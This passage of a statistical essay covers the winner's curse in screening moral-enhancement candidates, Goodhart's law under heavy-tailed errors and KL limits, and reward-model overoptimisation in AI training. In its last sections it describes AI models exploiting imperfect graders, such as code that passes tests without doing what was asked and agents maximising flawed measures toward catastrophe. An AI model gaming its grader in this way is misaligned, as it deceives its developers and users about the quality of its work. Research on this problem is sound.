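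The intervals have the same weakness. With a runner-up at 0.42, the corrected 95% interval runs from −1.23 to 1.03, about twice as wide as the usual one. An older approach, projection, widens the interval enough to cover all 20 candidates at once and gives −0.22 to 1.34. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, which applies the truncated curve only inside a slightly wider projection interval, so the result can't extend beyond that interval. The hybrid has a weaker guarantee, because it contains the true value 95% of the time on average over all the candidates that might have won, but not necessarily for the particular one that did.

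Their 2021 draft applies all this to an experiment on generosity, in which Karlan and List sent fundraising letters to 50,083 previous donors of a political charity. A third received a standard letter. The rest received one of 36 versions that promised to match their gift, differing in the match ratio, the size of the matching fund and the amount requested. The best version raised $1.52 per letter, against $0.81 for the standard one:

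| Method | Estimate for the best letter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Projection | none | $0.40 to $2.63 |
| Conditional on winning | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

A letter cannot raise a negative amount, so the conditional estimate has to be cut off at zero. The hybrid estimate of $0.20 also looks too low, since the average matching letter raised $0.92. Shrinking the best letter's result towards that average would give an estimate between $0.92 and $1.52, which seems much more believable. In simulations modelled on this experiment, the uncorrected estimate was too high practically every time, by a median of $0.61, while the corrected estimates were too low by a median of $0.18. But removing the bias also made the estimates more erratic, so they were no closer to the truth, with a typical error of $0.64 or $0.65, against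 $0.61 for the uncorrected estimate.

The first example in the version Andrews and colleagues published in 2024 is a job-training programme called JOBSTART. MIT's *How to avoid a “winner’s curse” for social programs* (2024) describes how researchers tested it in 13 American cities in the 1980s. It did little in 12 of them, but in San Jose participants later earned about $6,500 a year more than their peers. The Department of Labor then tried the programme in 12 new cities, and the gain did not recur. The corrected analysis suggests that San Jose's result was probably too large to be luck alone, even though the pattern looks like a textbook winner's curse. Something about the city or the way its staff ran the programme may have been different. Correcting for selection can therefore also show when a disappointing follow-up needs another explanation.

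Statisticians are still trying to shorten the intervals. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, present a "zoom correction" that adapts to the amount of selection bias and also covers the top several candidates. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add some randomness to the choice of winner and report shorter intervals than existing methods, with choices almost as good. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024), in *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility*, handle cases where a team carries several winners forward. They applied their method to four studies of small loans that had found significant effects, and two effects remained significant after the correction.

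When a screen of moral enhancers uses small groups, these methods mostly confirm that we can conclude little from the data alone. They are useful when people disagree too strongly about the prior to accept any shrunken estimate. In a screen of 20 candidates with 300 people per group, they would give reasonably short intervals whenever one candidate was clearly ahead.

### Testing the winner on new people

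A fresh sample removes the winner's curse without a prior, because the luck that made the candidate win does not carry over to people who weren't in the first trial. Statisticians sometimes do this within one study by sample splitting, choosing the winner from half the participants and estimating its effect from the other half. Andrews and colleagues point out that both the choice and the estimate then rest on less data. In the running screen, splitting the 1,200 people would leave 15 per group for choosing, and the winner's true effect would drop from 0.14 to 0.11.

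A separate retest avoids that loss, but 80% power to detect an effect of 0.14 takes about 800 people per group, as estimated earlier. That is 1,600 in total, a third more than the whole original screen. Even then the chance of success is only about 62%, because 0.14 is an average and this winner's true effect may well be smaller or negative.

Smaller retests can still be worthwhile. With 100 people per group, the standard error is 0.14, so a retest can't establish an effect of 0.14, but it will usually show that the original estimate of 0.56 was far too high. A retest is also the only remedy here that can expose an unblinded experimenter or some other fault in the first procedure, provided the second team runs its own procedure properly.

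The retest is also a good time to use a better measure. A team can screen 20 candidates with a quick game, then retest one or two of them by observing the conduct it cares about. But if the proxy validity is 0.4 and the winner's moral effect is 0.06, detecting that effect takes more than 4,000 people per group, even with a perfect measure of the goal.

Retesting only the winner relies too heavily on the other candidates' scores. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimates near the bottom of a ranking are biased downward, just as those near the top are biased upward, so some of the losers were merely unlucky. A team could instead spend 600 people on testing all 20 candidates, with 15 per group, and another 600 on retesting the top four, with 75 per group. If it chose the winner using data from both rounds, the winner's true effect would average about 0.17,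 compared with 0.14 for a one-round screen with the same 1,200 people. The highest of the four second-round estimates would still be too high, at about 0.30, but much less so than the one-round winner's estimate of 0.56.

### Megastudies and tournaments

Megastudies address the problem with very large samples. Duckworth and Milkman describe one in which 28 teams of scientists designed 22 text messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccine. The researchers assigned nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients to one of the messages or to none, about 30,000 per condition. All 22 messages raised vaccination. The best one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and two further studies supported using similar wording.

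Even at that scale, Duckworth and Milkman expect the top result to be too high, because the differences between messages are also small. They recommend adjusting it downward with James–Stein shrinkage, which is related to the empirical Bayes method. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reports that two flu-vaccine megastudies made such an adjustment to the estimate for their best message, while a large study of gym attendance noted the problem and called for replication.

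Collins, a behavioural scientist, uses the gym study to show that a megastudy can still be too small. The study tested 53 interventions on 61,293 gym members, or a little over 1,000 people per condition. The control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week, and the best intervention added 0.40 visits a week. Twenty-four interventions significantly outperformed the control, but the best one significantly outperformed fewer than half of the others.

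A rough calculation from his figures gives a standard error of about 0.07 visits for each condition's average. If all 53 interventions had been equally good, their estimates would have spanned about 0.32 visits by chance alone, and the actual spread was 0.43. So the study gives good evidence that such programmes get people to the gym, but much weaker evidence about which one to choose.

He also sees a dilemma in the argument for megastudies. Their advocates say that researchers cannot compare experiments from different settings, so they must test every intervention in one. But if settings matter that much, the best intervention in one gym chain may not be the best elsewhere. He suggests retesting the top interventions on new members and repeating the megastudy in other places, and he worries that the field is replacing theory with large-scale trial and error. The dilemma seems real but limited.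 The worst candidates can stay bad even when the ranking shifts between settings, and knowing which ones to drop is useful in a first screen.

*Intervention tournaments* are smaller versions of the same idea. Hameiri and Moore-Berg (2022), in a review with that title, distinguish contests among entries from many teams, among existing materials, and among versions made by one laboratory. In an example of the second kind that comes close to moral enhancement, Bruneau and co-authors collected videos intended to reduce hostility to Muslims and tested them against each other. The best was a two-minute interview with a Muslim American woman, who asked why people blame all Muslims for terrorist attacks but don't blame all Christians for Christian extremists. People asked to predict the results had underestimated it. Bruneau's group then confirmed the finding in several follow-up studies with a similar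 intervention.

In another contest the same group made ten videos to improve Colombians' attitudes towards former guerrillas. Most worked, and the best still had an effect 10 to 12 weeks later, whereas studies usually test people within a few minutes of treatment. Hameiri and Moore-Berg recommend adding candidates only while researchers can still distinguish each one from the control group. They also note that tournaments favour short, light interventions, because long ones are hard to run side by side. Tournaments would therefore rarely include a programme that needed months to change someone's character.

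Research on charitable giving is an example of a field that screened without a plan and then repeated some of its tests. *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, by Bekkers and co-authors, reviews this literature, and Lake (2026) summarises the findings in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*. Fewer than 1% of publications are replications. About 60% of those reached the same conclusion as the original, generally with a weaker effect. Of the papers the team could check automatically, 13% contained a statistical error that changed whether a result was significant, and 70% of these errors favoured the researchers' own hypothesis.

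The effects that held up include those of asking people directly, matching their gifts, offering tax incentives, and telling donors that little of their money goes to overhead. The ones that failed include those of pictures of watching eyes, public recognition, and describing one named victim instead of giving statistics. People with stronger prosocial values gave more, but reminding people of their values did not increase giving.

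Matching held up as a general tactic, even though the estimate for the best of Karlan and List's 36 matching letters shrinks drastically. The more reliable tactics tend to change the price of giving or the occasion for it without changing the donor's motives, so they would not count as moral enhancement on Douglas's definition. Attempts to change people's values did worse. Fundraising letters to donors differ from drugs given to patients, but this result is a reason to keep the prior average close to zero for candidates that are supposed to change motives.

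### How to divide 1,200 people

Suppose a team can recruit 1,200 people and must decide how many candidates to test, each in its own trial with its own placebo group. If the team tests more candidates, the best of them is likely to be better, but each trial has fewer people, so the best is harder to identify. The table shows the winner's average result if the true effects follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.15, as before. The last column shows the result if 19 candidates in 20 do nothing and one in 20 has a true effect of 0.6.

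| Candidates | People per group | Winner's reported effect | Its true effect | Its true effect if one in 20 is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

In the bell-curve case, the choice of design hardly affects how good the winner is. Its true effect is always between 0.12 and 0.15, but its reported effect more than quadruples across the four designs. A reader who compared the screens by reported effect would prefer the one with 40 candidates, although it does no better than the one with four. The winner's curse distorts what people believe about the winner far more than it distorts which candidate they choose. Shrinkage corrects that belief with no downside, and would reduce the four estimates to 0.12, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.12.

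The last column looks different even though the spread of the true effects, at 0.13, is nearly the same. Here the team's main risk is that the screen doesn't include the strong candidate, which happens 81% of the time with only four candidates. Testing 20 gives a winner more than twice as good as testing four. Azevedo and co-authors (2020) reached the general version of this result in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, using experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They found that many small tests work better than a few large ones if very large true effects are rare but not too rare, and that the reverse holds if most effects are modest.

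We do not know which case applies to moral enhancers. The largest early result in the oxytocin literature vanished on retesting, and the eight-year search that followed the first trust experiment found no effect close to 0.6. This gives little reason to expect a moral enhancer that works as well as the best medical treatments. Screening 10 to 20 candidates is a sensible compromise because it is best or nearly best under the bell curve and loses little if a few candidates are strong.

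Sharing one placebo group among all the candidates would help more than changing the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and one control group, the 1,200 people form 21 groups of 57. The winner's true effect rises from 0.14 to 0.21, and its reported effect falls from 0.56 to 0.37. With separate placebo groups, the team would need about 4,600 people to do as well. Chance error in the shared group would shift every candidate's estimate by the same amount, so it wouldn't change their ranking. A shared group is easy to arrange for written exercises or videos. It is harder for drugs and brain stimulation, because a saline spray can't serve as a placebo for an electrode, and participants who could tell which kind of treatment they were getting would no longer be blinded.

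### A better measure or a bigger screen

All these designs still measure money sent in a game. A single formula shows how the size of the screen and the quality of the measure combine:

winner's expected moral effect = *i* × √(signal share) × *r* × spread of moral effects

Here *i* is the average highest value, in standard deviations above the mean, when one value per candidate is drawn from a bell curve. It is 1.87 for 20 candidates. In the running example, the result is 1.87 × 0.50 × 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.056. Adding candidates raises *i*, but by less each time. Larger groups raise the signal share, which cannot exceed one. The result is proportional to proxy validity, *r*.

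Raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the winner's moral effect by a quarter, to 0.070. To get the same gain by testing more candidates, with 30 people per group as before, the team would have to test 60 instead of 20, using 3,600 people instead of 1,200. Enlarging the groups instead would take fewer people, but with 20 candidates it would still require about 58 per group, or 2,300 in all.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, found the same thing on a larger scale in drug discovery. Chemists can now make hundreds of times as many compounds a year as they could in the 1980s, and machines test them far more cheaply, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. To explain this, they modelled drug development as a series of tests that each correlate to some degree with success in patients. In their model,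 when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in that correlation can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested.

In the running example, the improvement in *r* is worth only a tripling of the number of candidates because the screen is so small. A pharmaceutical company that already tests 1,000 candidates would need more than 20,000 to match the same improvement, because the highest of many draws grows more slowly as the number of draws increases. A better measure therefore saves fewer candidates in a small screen of moral enhancers than in a drug company's screen, but researchers running the small screen also cannot afford to triple its size.

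Scannell and Bosley also offer a hypothesis for why validity might decline over time. A laboratory model that predicts well soon leads to good treatments, so researchers have less reason to keep using it, and the models still in use are disproportionately those that predict poorly. Their simulations show that a small fall in validity could explain the puzzle, but not that such a fall happened. The industry's costs may also have risen for other reasons.

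Combining measures is one way to raise *r*. If two games each have a validity of 0.4, and the non-moral effects on one are unrelated to those on the other, their average has a validity of about 0.53. The second game lengthens each session but requires no more participants. The gain is much smaller if the same non-moral change, such as a greater taste for risk, raises scores on both games. If the effects on the two games have a correlation of 0.6, the average has a validity of 0.45. A dictator game would therefore complement the trust game better than a second trust game would, because the dictator takes no risk.

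Researchers could not easily confirm that such a change had worked. Estimating *r* to within 0.1 would take about 270 interventions, even if they knew the effect of each one exactly. Scannell and Bosley note that many people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to care about or impossible to know. A team that screens moral enhancers therefore has to choose its measures mainly by asking what, besides better motives, could make people score well on them.

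## Extremal Goodhart: when the link between measure and goal breaks

Every forecast of a winner's moral effect so far has assumed that the moral effect is proportional to the measured effect. If the trust game has a proxy validity of 0.4, a candidate that raises transfers by 0.28 has twice the expected moral effect of one that raises them by 0.14, and a candidate that raised them by 2.8 would have twenty times the expected moral effect of the 0.14 candidate. Nobody has tested the prediction for an effect as large as 2.8. Laboratories have mostly seen small effects, and a linear relationship that fits those may not hold for larger ones.

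### Two ways the relationship can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. Extreme scores can arise under conditions unlike those in which people observed the link between the measure and the goal. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of their taxonomy, gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. He grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces and had little feeling in his feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball despite his height. People like him are so rare that they barely affect the correlation between height and basketball skill. A strong correlation across ordinary cases therefore doesn't guarantee that the link holds at the extremes.

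Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In "model insufficiency", one rule holds everywhere, but people estimated it from a narrow range, so their version is too simple. For example, someone might fit a straight line to a relationship that also contains a squared term. The line fits well in the range she observed because the squared term is tiny there, but that term dominates further out.

In a "change in regime", the rule linking the measure to the goal changes beyond some point. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so storms that produce its top reading do far more damage than the lower readings would suggest. The trust game has a similar limit because nobody can send more than 12 units. In the 2005 oxytocin experiment, the placebo group already sent 8.1 on average, so no treatment could have raised the average by more than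 about 1.3 standard deviations. A man who sends all 12 units gets the same score whether he sensibly trusts his partner or would give his savings to any stranger.

The link between measure and goal can also break within one person. A low dose of a sedative might make an irritable man calmer and kinder, while a high dose would reduce his aggression by putting him to sleep. His aggression score would keep improving as the dose increased.

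### A benefit that curves

Suppose a candidate shifts people's trust by *m* standard deviations, and the trust game measures this shift perfectly. Suppose also that

moral effect = *m* − 0.5*m*²

The first term stands for the gains from cooperating more readily, and the second for the cost of trusting people who don't deserve it. The exact numbers are only an illustration. They give these results:

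| Shift in trust (*m*) | Moral effect if the benefit were a straight line | Actual moral effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 |

The running screen's winner has a true effect of 0.14, where the curvature reduces the benefit by 7%, or about 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 160,000 people per group to detect a shortfall that small, even if they could measure the moral effect directly. An ordinary trial therefore couldn't distinguish the curve from a straight line. A team that extended the line from 0.14 to a shift of 3 would predict a moral effect of about 2.8, but a shift that large would do serious harm.

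Even though the average person is below the peak, some people are already past it. If the same curve describes how good each level of trust is, and trust is normally distributed, about one person in six starts out more trusting than is best. Raising everybody's trust by 0.14 would then leave about 18% of people worse off, although the average person gains.

Surveys show a curve like this, at least for income. *The Right Amount of Trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) used about 100,000 responses to the European Social Survey, which asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how much they can trust others. Income peaked at a rating of about 7. People who answered 0 earned 14% less than those at the peak, roughly the income gap associated with a college degree, and people who answered 10 earned 7.3% less. The decline after 7 was small at first, then steep between 9 and 10. An analyst who saw only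 the ratings from 0 to 7 would have concluded that more trust always goes with more income.

Butler and colleagues also found that more trusting people were more likely to be cheated by banks, tradesmen and sellers of food or second-hand goods. Income is not moral worth, and someone who is cheated may have behaved better than the cheat. The survey compares different people, so it can't show what would happen to one person if a drug made them more trusting. Still, a small increase in trust looks beneficial for most people, because Butler and colleagues estimated that in a country where the average trust rating is 5, income would be highest at 6.7.

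Under regressional Goodhart, a higher score normally still means a higher expected moral effect, but past the peak of the curve it means a *lower* moral effect, even though the game measures trust without error. More participants would only help researchers identify the most harmful candidate. Ordinary shrinkage doesn't help either, because it corrects the estimate of *m*, which is already right in this case.

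### How hard a selection presses

Whether selection reaches the harmful region depends partly on how strong it is. The usual measure of this strength is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities of the options before and after selection. It is the average logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each option, weighted by the options' probabilities after selection. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the KL divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place.

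If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If a rule always picks at random from the top 5% of options, each of those options becomes 20 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

Choosing the best of 20 random candidates presses less hard than that, because the winner comes from the top 5% only about 64% of the time. The calculation for the best of *K* goes like this:

1. Let *u* be the share of all possible candidates that score below a given one. For a candidate picked at random, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
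2. A candidate wins only if the other *K* − 1 all score below it, so winning makes a candidate at *u* more likely by a factor of *K* × *u*^(*K*−1).
3. The logarithm of this factor is ln *K* + (*K* − 1) ln *u*.
4. For the winner, ln *u* averages −1/*K*, so the divergence is ln *K* − (*K* − 1)/*K*.

| Candidates | Pressure, in nats |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

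Optimisation pressure grows very slowly with the number of candidates, so, as OpenAI notes, picking the best of a sample is suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

The formula is only an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers had long treated it as exact. It is close to exact when the same option is unlikely to come up twice. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and keeps the better result, the pressure can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many tosses they make, because the only options are heads and tails. Similarly, a screen whose 20 candidates include eight near-identical versions of one hormone applies less than 2.0 nats of pressure.

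If the scores follow a bell curve, selection pressure of *D* nats can raise their average by at most √(2*D*) standard deviations. At 2.0 nats the limit is about 2.0 standard deviations, and picking the best of 20 achieves 1.87. At 5.9 nats the limit is 3.4, and picking the best of 1,000 achieves 3.2. Nearly tripling the pressure therefore less than doubles the increase in the average score.

In a noisy screen, much of the selection pressure favors candidates with lucky measurement errors. The screen in the running example applies 2.0 nats of pressure to the *estimates* but shifts the distribution of *true* effects on the money sent by only about 0.45 nats, roughly as much as picking the best of three candidates measured without error.

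*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a formal case for moderate pressure. It proves that a sufficiently capable AI agent maximising an imperfect measure will cause catastrophe unless the measure carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some measure exists that would improve on the status quo, however little information is available. The curved benefit is similar, since any shift between 0 and 2 is better than none. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable measure exists, so someone would still have to find it and decide how much pressure is safe.

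### Light and heavy tails

The harm here comes from the curved shape of the goal. Strong selection can also fail when the goal has no curve and the proxy is the goal plus unrelated error, as in the regressional case. Whether it does depends on how common very large errors are.

An error is *light-tailed* if large values become rare at least as fast as an exponential decay, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rare more slowly than any exponential. The bell curve is light-tailed and produces a value more than five standard deviations above average about once in 3.5 million draws. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed and does so about once in 600.

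Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two results about raising the score that an option must reach, both assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If the error has a tail as light as a bell curve's and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal eventually returns to the average of all the options, as if nobody had selected at all.

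The most likely way to get a high score depends on how heavy the tails of the goal and error distributions are. Suppose both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and an option's goal and error add up to a score of 6. A goal of 3 plus an error of 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a goal of 0 plus an error of 6, because a bell curve makes one extreme value much rarer than two moderate ones. High scorers therefore tend to have a high goal value. With heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two moderate ones. If only the error has a heavy tail, nearly all of the very highest scorers have an ordinary goal value and an enormous error.

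A few odd candidates are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose moral effects have a spread of 0.15 across candidates, as before, and effects on the proxy alone have the same spread in 99 candidates out of 100. In the remaining one, the spread is 1.5, perhaps because some drugs leave people too disoriented to care about money. Even if the trials are so large that chance plays no part, the results look like this:

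| Effect on the proxy | Chance that the candidate is an odd one | Expected moral effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 0.02 |

A candidate that scores 0.6 is a much better choice than one that scores 1.0. Over any range a trial is likely to record, this error has the same effect as a heavy-tailed one, although a mixture of two bell curves has light tails very far out. Without the odd candidates, the expected moral effect would always be half the score.

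### Why a limit on pressure may not help

Developers of AI systems commonly try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point, which is similar to limiting the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting the KL divergence can fail completely. Whenever the scores at the starting point are heavy-tailed, the average score can be made arbitrarily high while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

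The proof is short enough to sketch. To raise the average by at least 1:

1. Shift the scale so that the average score is zero, and choose a high threshold *t*.
2. Raise the probability of a score above *t* to 1/*t*, and scale down everything below *t* to make room.
3. Scores above *t* now occur 1/*t* of the time and are each worth more than *t*, so together they add at least 1 to the average, however high *t* is.
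4. The cost in nats is at most about 1/*t* times the logarithm of how rare such scores originally were.
5. In a heavy-tailed distribution that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the cost falls towards zero as *t* rises.

The table shows how many nats it takes to raise the average by about 1 by giving scores above a threshold *t* a probability of 1/*t*. Under the original distribution, the heavy-tailed scores exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*³. Raising the average by 1,000 instead requires a probability of 1,000/*t* and a higher threshold.

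| Threshold *t* | Share of picks above it | Cost, heavy-tailed scores | Cost, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 |

When scores follow a bell curve, aiming for rare, huge scores is an inefficient way to raise the average. Shifting all the scores up a little takes much less KL divergence, 0.5 nats. When the distribution has a heavy tail, the same gain takes less divergence as the targeted scores become rarer and larger.

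When the divergence is close to zero, the average of a light-tailed goal can barely change, so the measured gain is nearly all error. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the same result, points out that such a system would behave normally almost all the time, which would make the problem hard to notice. A commenter replied that scores this extreme should be easy to spot as outliers in the training records, and the post now reads "difficult" where it used to read "impossible".

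The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case the goal might grow too. They also note that a measure with a light tail or an upper limit prevents the problem, though an artificial limit can cause other harm. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

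Others have replaced the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting a related quantity, the Rényi divergence, keeps the score from growing without bound under certain kinds of heavy tail. That alone does not make a high score a sign of a good result.

### Weak, strong and benign cases

Even when selection still raises the goal, the measure may be becoming a worse guide to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between measure and goal among the highest-scoring options. If the error follows a bell curve, this correlation fades, but extremely slowly. If the error decays exponentially and the goal can only lie between 0 and 1, the goal rises to a plateau, after which further selection is useless. If the error follows a power law,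 in which the chance of a large value falls in proportion to some power of its size, the goal rises at first and then drops back to its unselected average. During the drop, the correlation among the top scorers is negative.

The drop happens because an option that does poorly on the goal needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to exceed the size needed. The very highest scores therefore tend to belong to the poorer options.

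El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for such cases that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/*r*² − 1) can be counterproductive, where *r* is the correlation between measure and goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, this means selecting no fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the best of 20, or roughly the top 5%, would need a correlation of about 0.999. They derived the rule for small errors, so it can't be applied to an *r* of 0.4, but it shows that even a high correlation may not protect against this problem when the errors have heavy tails.

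If the goal instead has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. For moral enhancers, a heavier tail in the goal would mean that a few candidates do enormous good and that nothing produces equally large effects on the proxy alone.

All these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption in two settings. They also sort the outcomes by what happens to the goal:

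| Case | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure becomes uninformative among the top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" for selection that becomes useless and "strong" for selection that becomes harmful. Under the newer definitions, a case where the goal rises and then falls back to its average counts as weak, because the average is above the minimum.

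Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign case when goal and error follow a joint bell curve, whether or not the two are related. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which is stricter than necessary. In the running example, where *r* is 0.4 and the moral effect and the proxy have equal spreads, the error varies slightly more than the moral effect, yet the expected moral effect still rises with the proxy score.

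Their other setting combines an exponentially distributed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is low. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*², doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter, compared with a sixteenth if the chance shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*⁴. When error and goal are related, the thickness of the tail alone does not determine the outcome.

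### When the error depends on the goal

In practice, it is hard to believe that the error is independent of the goal. A drug that greatly increases the money people send probably also changes their judgement, which affects whether sending more is good. The largest errors then occur in particular kinds of candidate, and the theorem that the goal keeps rising under light-tailed error no longer applies.

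That theorem can fail if its condition is relaxed to require only that errors be light-tailed and average zero at every level of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a goal value between −1 and 1 get a bell-curved error with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. An option with no error can score 6 only if its goal value is 6, which is extremely rare. Mediocre options reach 6 by luck far more often, so they make up nearly all the high scorers.

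Kwa and colleagues state that the average goal of the selected options then tends to 0. Their numbers give 1 instead, because the better options within the mediocre band need slightly less luck to pass the threshold and so dominate the selection as it rises. The objection still holds. If every option had the same errors, the average goal would grow without limit as selection became stricter, but measuring the best options more accurately keeps it from ever passing 1.

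Kwa and colleagues accept the point. In the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one of them calls independence "pretty unrealistic" and says no obvious weaker condition will do. He expects large errors to be common in practice, so that the result depends mostly on how good or bad the options with extremely high errors are. They also suspect that dependence explains why, in experiments with AI reward models, stronger optimisation has led to worse results on the goal even though the scores appear light-tailed.

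When the error depends on the goal, selection can also give a much worse result than no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. At every level of the goal, the error averages zero and has the same standard deviation, so checking the measure's average accuracy and spread would not reveal the problem. Only the tails differ, with extreme errors more common at lower levels of the goal.

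El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a small simulation of a system that recommends content to a user. The measure underestimates how strongly past content shapes what the user wants next. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best version scores 56,539 on the goal, but the version that scores highest on the measure gets only 986, less than 2% as much. Choosing the best of 100,000 applies about 10.5 nats of selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the version with the highest measure can do disastrously on the goal even when the correlation is 0.8.

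Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from these theorems that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing the tail of an error that nobody can write down. They want a fixed limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They also call the harmful case a plausible default, but that claim is less secure. If the tails are unknown, the theorems cannot show which case is typical, so the claim has to rest on the many ways a measure can omit something people care about.

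For a drug, researchers can at least look for the breaking point by raising the dose in steps. In the curved example, the shortfall is 0.125 at a shift of 0.5, well before the benefit peaks at 1, and a trial with about 1,000 people per group would have a good chance of detecting it. But researchers would have to measure the moral effect itself at each step, because trust game scores would keep improving steadily. The harm would also have to build up gradually. A change in regime, such as the sedative putting the man to sleep, might give no warning at the previous dose.

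## Strong optimisation of imperfect measures in AI training

Nobody has raised the dose of a moral enhancer far enough to see its benefit fall. In AI training, optimising a measure more strongly mostly takes more computer time, so researchers have been able to continue until results on the intended goal got worse.

### How developers train a model against a score

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, again and again, which word or piece of a word comes next. Learning from existing writing makes its text plausible, but a plausible answer can still be a bad one. To improve the answers, developers need a measure of quality. People can't mark the enormous number of answers that training uses up, so developers build a second program, the *reward model*, to do the marking. The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

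1. The language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. People repeat this for thousands of pairs.
2. Developers train the reward model on these choices. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a number, and training adjusts it until the answers that people preferred get the higher numbers.
3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
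4. Developers adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones, then go back to step 3.

The score is a proxy for how good an answer is. The reward model learned from a limited sample of people's choices, so it only approximates them, and people sometimes choose an answer that merely looks right. For coding and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a set of tests for code. This check is also a proxy, since code can pass the tests without doing what the user asked. People in the field call anything that assigns the score a *grader*.

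### The gold-model experiment

To check whether the goal keeps improving along with the score, researchers would normally have to ask people for fresh judgements throughout training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

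The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model wrote *n* answers and they kept the one with the highest proxy score, as a screen keeps the best of *n* candidates. In reinforcement learning, they changed the language model itself, step by step, to raise the proxy score.

Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. In both, "distance" is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of selection pressure from the last section, and the gold score starts at zero:
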